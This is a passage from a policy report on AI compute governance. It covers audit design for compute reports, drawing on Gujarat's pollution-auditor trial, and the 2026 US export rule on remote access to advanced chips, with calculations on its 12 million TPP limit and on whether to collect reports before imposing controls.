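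For compute reporting, the exercise might begin with a notice that a little-known company will start a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in ten days. The company attaches test results showing that its previous model helped with designing a pathogen. The instructor then announces that the company refuses to delay the run, and later that its cloud provider's records list twice as many chips as the notice. Observers write down when the report reached someone with authority to act, what that person decided, and whether the law allowed that decision.

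*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used three scenarios to look for gaps in how the US government detects AI threats, escalates them to senior officials and responds. A compute report mostly helps with detection, so it could reveal a threat and still never get past a junior official. The paper also cites a 2023 Federal Emergency Management Agency report that listed exercises among the significant gaps in national preparedness, so officials may have had little practice.

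The scenarios should vary. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that governments otherwise tend to react to whichever risk is prominent. A few scenarios should be false alarms, since an office that treats every large run as an emergency will soon exhaust its staff and annoy the companies it depends on.

A regulator could also use the exercise to estimate whether reports change decisions. One team would receive the compute notice, and another would receive only what newspapers would have published. If both made the same decision on the same day, the notice would have added nothing in that scenario. This comparison is only a rough guide if there are few teams. Officials may also be bolder in an exercise than when a real company could sue them, so a failed exercise is stronger evidence than a successful one.

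### Auditing a random sample of reports

Once companies start filing, the regulator can audit some of the reports by checking their compute figures against logs and cloud records. If it chooses the reports at random, companies can't predict which ones it will audit, and it can use the results to estimate how accurate the unaudited reports are.

Suppose each report has a 20% chance of an audit and five reports are false. The chance that officials miss all five is 0.8^5, or 33%, so they have a 67% chance of catching at least one. If only one report is false, they have a 20% chance of catching it.

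| Share of reports audited | One false report | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table's figures hold only if an audit always exposes a false report. If audits did so only 70% of the time, a 20% sample would have a 53% chance of catching at least one of five false reports, and a 14% chance of catching a false report if there were only one.

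An audit that finds no false reports is only limited evidence that companies are reporting accurately. If officials audited ten of 50 reports and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 12 of the 50 were false. Random audits are therefore good at revealing widespread misreporting but poor at catching a single determined company, which may be the one that matters most. Repeating the audits helps a little. At that rate, a developer that lied in four quarterly reports in a row would have a 59% chance of being audited at least once.

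### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

An audit's reliability depends on the auditor, and companies usually choose and pay their own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court order had required some of Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state's pollution board. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably made up their readings.

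The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
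4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system to measure how inaccurate its reports were. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

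Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations less than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% drop. The drop was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate shrinks by a third or more if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how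 the pollution board punished violations. The board usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity only when pollution was many times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The new system had no clear effect on missing reports. In each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit, though some may have been exempt.

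Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence who audited whom. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, attributes the adoption partly to the pollution board's involvement from the start and to broad agreement that the old system was failing.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Other important issues* (2022), by India's national auditor, the CAG, examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. It found that only six calculated how much air pollution the plant emitted, and that five of those calculations were wrong. The pollution board had not raised the missing figures with the plants' auditors. The state had also cut the board's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, leaving fewer people to follow up. India's 2025 national audit rules may bring back the original problem, because they let companies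 hire their own auditors and leave payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

### What a compute regulator could copy

A compute regulator could assign auditors itself and pay them a flat fee from a fund that all covered companies pay into. It could do this even with very few companies, since the main purpose is to stop a developer from dismissing an auditor who reports an unwelcome finding.

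Repeating a sample of the audits would be easier for training runs than it was for factories in Gujarat. A factory's emissions may change between visits, so an auditor and an engineer can both be honest and still disagree. Training logs stay the same between audits, so a second auditor should get almost the same total from them. One of the auditors should also check the cloud provider's records, in case the developer has altered the logs.

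The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Gujarat could rank dozens of audit firms, but a compute regulator might have three or four, each with only a few audits a year. The regulator could instead give every auditor an imaginary training run whose total compute it already knew, and stop using those who got the total badly wrong.

To look for companies that never filed a report, the regulator could pick 20 large customers at random from cloud providers' records each year and check whether they had filed every required report. If officials found three unreported runs among the 20, they would have good reason to check all the large customers.

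### Introducing the duty in stages

A regulator can learn more from a new rule if it plans, before the rule takes effect, for some companies to start reporting earlier than others. J-PAL describes how Gujarat staggered entry to a pollution-trading scheme in Surat. Officials randomly chose half of 344 factories to join first, and those factories emitted 20% to 30% less than the ones still waiting.

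The same design would not work well for compute, because there are too few companies. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether reporting makes companies protect their models better, so it requires six companies to report this year and six others to start next year. Even if five of the six reporting companies improved their security and only one of the others did, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time if reporting had no effect. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, which here would require a difference of at least five companies, for example five against none.

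The regulator would therefore probably miss even a large effect. If reporting raised a company's chance of improving its security from 30% to 70%, this comparison would detect the difference only about 9% of the time, so finding no effect would be almost no evidence that the rule didn't work.

A finer measure, such as a security score, would help, but not enough. With six companies in each group, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 1.8 standard deviations or larger. The regulator would need about 350 companies in each group, with one score per company, to have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as the fall in pollution in Gujarat. It would also have to go a year without reports from half the companies, which is a lot to give up for such an uncertain answer.

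Starting with the largest developers would be safer, but the developers that had to report would then also differ from the rest in size and resources. The EU's later deadline for older models would allow a comparison between old and new models, but changes in the technology could also explain any difference.

With a dozen companies, auditing every report may be better than sampling or comparing groups. Auditing each company once a year, at 80 hours per audit, would take 960 hours, or 60% of one full-time job. Officials would then know how many of the audited reports were accurate instead of estimating it from two or three. They could also trace what happened to each report after it arrived. The audits would show which reports were late, wrong or unread, but they wouldn't prove what companies would have done without the rule.

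If the number of reports grew to 300, full audits would take 15 people. The regulator could instead audit every run that was very large or close to the threshold, and a random share of the rest.

### Deciding in advance what would count as success

Officials should write down their measures of success and the date of the first review before any report arrives, because later they will be tempted to choose whichever measure looks best. With so few reports, the targets should be numbers of cases, not percentages. If 12 reports arrive in a year, using one more or one fewer changes the use rate by about eight percentage points. A clearer target would be for officials to name at least two runs that they learned about only from a report, or that a report told them about early enough to do something they otherwise couldn't have done.

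A first review after a year would give officials several quarterly reports to examine, or at least one full round of notices. Some events should trigger an earlier review. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* calls these pre-agreed "signposts". For a compute rule, they might include a dangerous ability in a model below the threshold, or more notices than the staff can read within a month. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing emergency changes to the threshold but setting a minimum period between ordinary ones, so that companies can plan.

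The table sets out how a regulator could respond to the results.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reports reveal runs or dates that officials did not know, in time to act, and officials use them | Keep the rule |
| Important models keep appearing below the threshold | Change it: lower the threshold or add another trigger |
| Tests repeatedly find little risk in models just above the threshold | Change it: raise the threshold |
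| Companies get different totals for the same sample run | Change it: rewrite the counting rules |
| Reports are accurate but arrive too late | Change it: require earlier notice |
| Audits or cloud records reveal false or missing reports | Change it: assign auditors, check more records and enforce penalties |
| Officials don't read the reports, or lack the power to act on them | Change it: provide staff or powers, or ask for less |
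| Two reviews in a row find that reports add nothing to other sources and change no decisions | Repeal the rule |

The case for repeal would be strongest if another law already gave officials the same information just as early. There would also be a case for repeal if officials still ignored the reports after receiving more staff and a shorter form, because companies would be paying to produce information nobody used and the government would be storing secrets needlessly. A year without an alarming report would not justify repeal, since reassuring reports are useful too.

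## Export controls on cloud compute

An export-control rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, giving American officials another possible source of information about large-scale computing. It requires a licence when data centres outside the United States use American chips to supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. Unlike a compute-reporting rule, it lets officials stop such use, but both rules depend on much of the same information about who is using which chips.

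### Why chip controls did not clearly cover renting

US export controls traditionally apply when someone sends a controlled item, such as a chip or software, to a foreign country or person. A customer who rents computing over a network (remote access) receives no such item, because the chips stay in the data centre. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity this way was outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

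This became important once the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In October 2023, BIS extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of such companies also need a licence (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy H100s but could apparently rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

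### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

The best public estimate of China's remote access to computing is rough. In its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites reports that China may have remote access to computing equivalent to 670,000 H100s. It calculates that this would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform about 8.4 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for about 840 training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 if companies used them for nothing else.

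An increase of 60% implies that China already had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI attributed about the same number of chips to China, but this is weak confirmation because both figures may come from the same data.

Trade data also provide indirect evidence. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting the chips to Chinese companies would explain this, but so would smuggling them into China, and some of the growth must have come from other customers.

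These sources show that renting chips was attractive to Chinese companies and apparently lawful, and they suggest that it was common. They don't show how many large models those companies trained on rented chips. Measuring how much renting helped Chinese developers would require the cloud providers' records.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, BIS proposed the rules for cloud providers that Biden's order had called for. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and file the reports on foreign training runs that the order described. BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The rules would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own chips, unless it was reselling an American provider's service.

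In the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have had a national cap, and BIS would normally have approved applications below it. These limits would have restricted renting indirectly, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, which would have made it harder to train a model abroad for a Chinese customer and then send it to China.

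Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, companies had little guidance on renting compute beyond the old advisory opinions and the disputed phrase "for an entity".

In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under existing laws and regulations (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Bill Huizenga, another supporter, argued that a company that can't buy a chip shouldn't be able to rent it either.

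The Senate has a narrower version, S. 3519. The two differ mainly in which services they cover.

| Type of cloud service | What the customer gets | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Direct use of rented machines | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | A managed system for training or running models | Covered | Not covered |
| Software | A finished program, such as a chatbot | Apparently covered | Not covered |

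IAPS wants the Senate to add platform services to its bill, since a company can train a large model on one without renting the machines directly. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could avoid the law by adding a layer of software. The House bill raises a different problem, because if it covers software services, BIS could control foreign access to American AI models as well as to chips, a much larger power than most of the debate was about.

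The Senate bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless the Senate acts before then.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

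Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

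The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, its operator needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt. National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could therefore still rent a large cluster in Texas, the kind of arrangement that the January 2024 proposal would have brought to officials' attention.

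A restricted company can't avoid the limit just by using an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which extends the limit to computing that an unrestricted customer uses to train models for a restricted company or to provide models to it. If a Singaporean firm rents chips and trains a model for a client in Shanghai, the data centre needs to know about the client. The wording about providing models could cover many more cases, since many AI companies have some Chinese customers.

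An operator also can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", sites connected by a physical or digital network so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on how to treat separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7 million TPP, their total exceeds the limit but neither company's share does. If officials count each customer separately, a developer could spread its work among companies that appear unrelated.

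#### Knowledge and customer checks

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A supplier can't protect itself by not asking, because BIS expects it to obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

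This gives data centres a strong reason to collect the ownership information that a compute regulator would also want, because without it they may be unable to buy more chips. But private companies hold the information, and BIS sees it only if it asks or if someone applies for a licence.

BIS will consider applications for the new licence case by case. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), selling advanced chips directly to China is harder because BIS presumes it will refuse applications, with a limited exception for less powerful chips.

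#### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that applying by then is not enough. An operator could therefore miss the deadline because BIS was slow to process its application. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although 12 million TPP seems the natural reading.

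The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. The computing must serve only that purpose, and a system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. A supplier using the exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier has made. This is a small compute-reporting rule inside an export control, although it covers the uses BIS considers least dangerous.

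BIS may find these reports hard to verify, because a company could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night without changing the number of chips it reports. The rule is also inconsistent. Its summary and text exempt recommender systems from the licence requirement, but according to Katten, the preamble allows operators serving them to continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence.

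#### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity, the date, the destination, and all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents (National Law Review, 2026).

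These monthly reports could help BIS build the register of clusters that a compute-reporting rule would need. They would show how much computing power American companies were adding in the five countries, though not what those companies did with it.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

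989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a restricted company can use 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. National Law Review calculates that it takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
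| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit. The cluster threshold in Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second, was about 130 times the peak speed of 758 H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s is also far too small for satellites to identify reliably, so BIS will have to rely on documents and people to find most clusters of this size.

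At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's training threshold.

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | TPP of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 386 days | About 3,250 | 51 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (US threshold) | 10.6 years | About 32,500 | 514 million |

A restricted company would need more than four times the limit to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months, and more than 40 times the limit for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Almost any rented cluster that could train a very large model in a reasonable time should exceed the limit, if its data centre is outside the United States and uses chips covered by US controls.

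The limit and a training threshold nonetheless cover different things, because TPP measures the computing power available to a customer, regardless of how or for how long the customer uses it. Whether a developer has to report a run above 10^25 FLOP would also depend on which countries' reporting rules apply. The examples below assume 40% utilisation.

| Example | Above the 12 million TPP limit for restricted companies? | Above a training threshold of 10^25? |
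|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Japan and trains one model for 90 days | Yes | Yes, about 1.5 × 10^25 |
| It uses the same chips only to run a finished chatbot | Yes | No |
| It rents 700 H100s in Japan and trains one model for two years | No | Yes, about 1.7 × 10^25 |
| It rents 5,000 H100s in Texas and trains one model for 90 days | Outside the rule | Yes |
| A French company trains one model on 5,000 H100s in France for 90 days | Outside the rule | Yes |

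The limit would identify large training runs with low precision, since many companies rent a thousand chips without training anything near 10^25. Low precision is a bigger problem here than in a reporting rule, because each company over the limit needs a licence and may have to stop. But BIS has a reason to accept it. Its stated aim is to prevent advanced models from being run, as well as trained, for military and intelligence purposes, and a training threshold would not cover running them.

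Capacity is also easier to measure in advance. A data centre operator knows how many chips a contract covers before the customer starts using them. A licence application could therefore reach BIS earlier than an EU compute notice reaches the Commission. The application would state the customer and the number of chips, but BIS would have to ask what the customer planned to train.

### Does BIS have the authority?

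The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate the export and re-export of items, and their transfer within a foreign country. BIS presents the new rule as a control on how people use exported chips, which would keep it within those powers. When a data centre starts renting to a restricted company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips.

WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly supports every part of this. BIS reasoned in earlier guidance that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. Lawler and other House members plainly thought so in January.

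BIS's case seems fairly good for new shipments. Export rules already restrict chips according to who will use them and for what, and a seller who knows a Chinese company will rent the chips is in much the same position as one who knows it will receive them. The case is weaker for a data centre that already owns its chips and accepts a new customer, because no item is transferred. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

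BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. It says "for an entity" always covered chips bought for a data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of the computing. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable".

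BIS can argue that "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and that it wrote the phrase nine years after its 2014 opinion. But if BIS had always read the phrase this way, it is strange that it told companies so only in November 2026. A data centre that relied on the published opinions would have a reasonable defence, though reporting itself to BIS could still be risky.

The claim also matters for small data centres because BIS applies no minimum number of chips to the older requirement. A site with 600 H100s could need a licence if a Chinese company used 400 of them, even though 400 H100s are well below 12 million TPP.

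The administration may have been divided. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the bureau stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue this one. If passed, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority from then on, but it wouldn't settle whether companies broke the law in 2024 or 2025.

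### Objections and early reactions

Because the comment period is still open, law firms' advice to their clients is the clearest guide to industry's objections. These firms represent the companies that will have to comply, so they have reason to emphasize the difficulties.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the rule to be burdensome, mainly because operators must track TPP across all their customers and find out what those customers do for others. Existing contracts may not give an operator the right to ask. WilmerHale considers the limit notably low, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the limit and how BIS adds up linked sites.

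The objection about tracking is not very persuasive for direct customers, since a data centre has to know how many chips each one rents in order to bill it. Tracing indirect customers is much harder. A provider may be unable to discover that a Singaporean customer's own client belongs to a Chinese group, and the customer may treat its client list as confidential. BIS could reduce the burden by accepting signed statements from customers below a certain size.

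In addition to collecting paperwork and requiring some overseas providers to use its tracking software, Nvidia has said that it will limit sales to customers that rent mainly to Chinese companies. This limit resembles BIS's 50% test more than the new one, because it depends on the customer's main business. A provider that rented 40,000 of its 100,000 H100s to Chinese companies would not be renting mainly to them, but it would be supplying more than 50 times the 12 million TPP limit. Nvidia's policy may therefore affect small specialised providers most, leaving BIS to regulate the largest ones.

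Malaysia is taking a different approach. Shortly before the rule came out, its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The government could then estimate each data centre's computing power, but it would need customer records to know who was renting it. Malaysia has a good reason to share what it learns with Washington, because BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation when deciding on licences for the five countries.

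## Whether to gather reports before tightening cloud controls

BIS restricted rented computing before it had regular reports on who was renting it. It could instead have made data centres report their Chinese customers, studied the reports and then decided whether to impose a limit. The better order depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do and how much officials would learn from the reports.

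### The case for reporting first

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives that as its main conclusion, although it considers the equivalent of 670,000 H100s likely if press reports are right. ChinaTalk's analysts put the figure at 1.2 million in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, or about a fifth of China's computing, after estimating the share at more than a third in April. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, argued that such uncertainty was itself a reason to make cloud providers identify their customers, even if the government did not intend to stop the rentals.

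Reports would also help officials choose a limit. Suppose they showed that ten of 100 restricted customers rented 90% of the computing, and that each of the others rented fewer than 5,000 H100s. BIS could then set the limit at 5,000 H100s and control 90% of the computing with ten licences. BIS chose a limit of about 757 H100s and apparently gave no estimate of the computing involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

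A reporting rule is much cheaper than a ban. BIS's 2024 proposal for American developers might have cost the industry about $1 million a year. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a single $1.2 billion deal that gave China's Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips, 45 times the new limit, from a Japanese cloud provider. If the control turned out to be unnecessary, learning that by losing a few such contracts would be expensive.

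A reporting duty is also easier to reverse than a ban, because companies stop filing once the government repeals it. Former customers may not return after a ban is lifted, because some will have rewritten their software for Chinese chips.

### The case for controlling first

If a government waits for reports before tightening controls, it can't take back the models that developers train in the meantime, whereas it could later repeal a control. On the 670,000 estimate, six months of renting would provide enough computing for about 420 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Delay also lets more companies sign long contracts, which a government will find harder to cancel than to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of Southeast Asia's new capacity to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

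Collecting reports might also warn the customers concerned. On 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions. Traders had also begun stockpiling restricted chips for sale in China, according to the story, which appears in HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. The evidence is thin. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) attributes it to three unnamed people, and the companies were discussing deals and had not necessarily signed any. They were also reacting to a possible ban, not to a reporting rule. But if officials said they were collecting reports to decide on a ban, customers would probably react similarly.

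Finally, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, and none of these smugglers would have filed a report. If BIS set its limit from reports alone, it would be basing that limit only on customers who cooperated.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that conceals its owner under a reporting rule can do the same under a licensing rule. The threat of losing their chip supply does give data centres a stronger reason to find out who the owner is, but a government could attach the same penalty to a reporting duty.

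### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI regulation in general. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that requires a large commitment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of proof makes the evidence harder to obtain.

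Casper and colleagues give several reasons. AI companies disclose selectively, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful missions. And tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

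Their own proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will improve understanding. If a compute threshold makes some harmless developers register with the government, the main drawback is unnecessary paperwork. Their list of 15 worthwhile measures includes registering models and documenting how much compute developers use, who provides it and where.

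Bommasani's side has since moved closer to this position, or at least made the common ground clearer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that advised California, counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. It also recommends "evidence-generating policy" to improve later decisions. Both sides therefore want governments to require more disclosure now, and neither would wait for a catastrophe. They still differ on how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies do.

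On this view, BIS should have required reports on large cloud customers long ago. It is less clear that BIS should also have required licences, because officials can refuse a licence, which makes licensing much closer to substantive regulation. Bommasani et al. (2024) would presumably want strong evidence for a licence requirement, and Casper et al. allow for waiting.

Some developers object that disclosure will lead to heavier rules, and Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Both sides are mainly discussing companies that a government regulates at home. The reply is fair in that setting, but it would not reassure a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, which would have good reason to keep its name out of the reports.

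### A worked decision

A small calculation with invented figures can illustrate the choice. Suppose a needless control causes a loss of 60, and delaying a necessary one by six months causes a loss of 100. A control is necessary only if it would reduce dangerous uses enough to justify the burden it imposes, so one that developers could easily evade is needless. Suppose also that reports would settle whether the control is necessary in six months, and that collecting them takes the same resources whether or not the control is already in place.

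Let p be the chance that the control is necessary. Controlling now has an expected cost of 60 × (1 − p), and waiting has an expected cost of 100 × p. The two are equal when

p = 60 ÷ (60 + 100) = 37.5%.

If officials think there is a 30% chance that the control is necessary, the expected harm is 42 from controlling now and 30 from waiting, so they should wait. At 50%, the expected harm is 30 from controlling now and 50 from waiting, so they should control now. They don't need to think the control is probably necessary, because in this example delaying a necessary control does more harm than imposing an unnecessary one.

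But reports may be slow or wrong. The table assumes that each further six months of delay costs another 100. In the rows with 80% accuracy, officials draw the wrong conclusion one time in five. If they reject a necessary control, they discover the error six months later, at a cost of 100. If they adopt a needless one, it costs the usual 60.

| Quality of the reports | Cost of waiting if the control is necessary | Cost of waiting if it is needless | Control now if the chance exceeds |
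|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after 3 months | 50 | 0 | 54.5% |
| Correct after 6 months | 100 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Correct after 12 months | 200 | 0 | 23.1% |
| 80% accurate after 6 months | 120 | 12 | 28.6% |
| 80% accurate after 12 months | 220 | 12 | 17.9% |

If reports would be slow and unreliable, a government gains less by waiting for them, which strengthens the case for tightening cloud controls now. A government that could collect good reports in three months, perhaps through a mandatory survey of the largest cloud providers, would have a much better case for waiting.

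The result is sensitive to the cost of a needless control. If that cost also grew with time, reaching 120 over a year, the threshold for 12-month reports would return to 37.5%. If a needless control cost 300, because it permanently drove customers to Chinese suppliers, officials should wait for six-month reports unless they were more than 75% sure. Nobody has published good estimates of the real costs, so the example is more useful for finding where two officials disagree than for deciding what to do.

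### What the United States did

The United States first proposed reporting requirements, then adopted controls without putting those requirements in place. BIS finalized neither of its 2024 reporting proposals, one for developers and one for cloud providers. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues warned that the developer rule might stall permanently, and BIS has not revived it.

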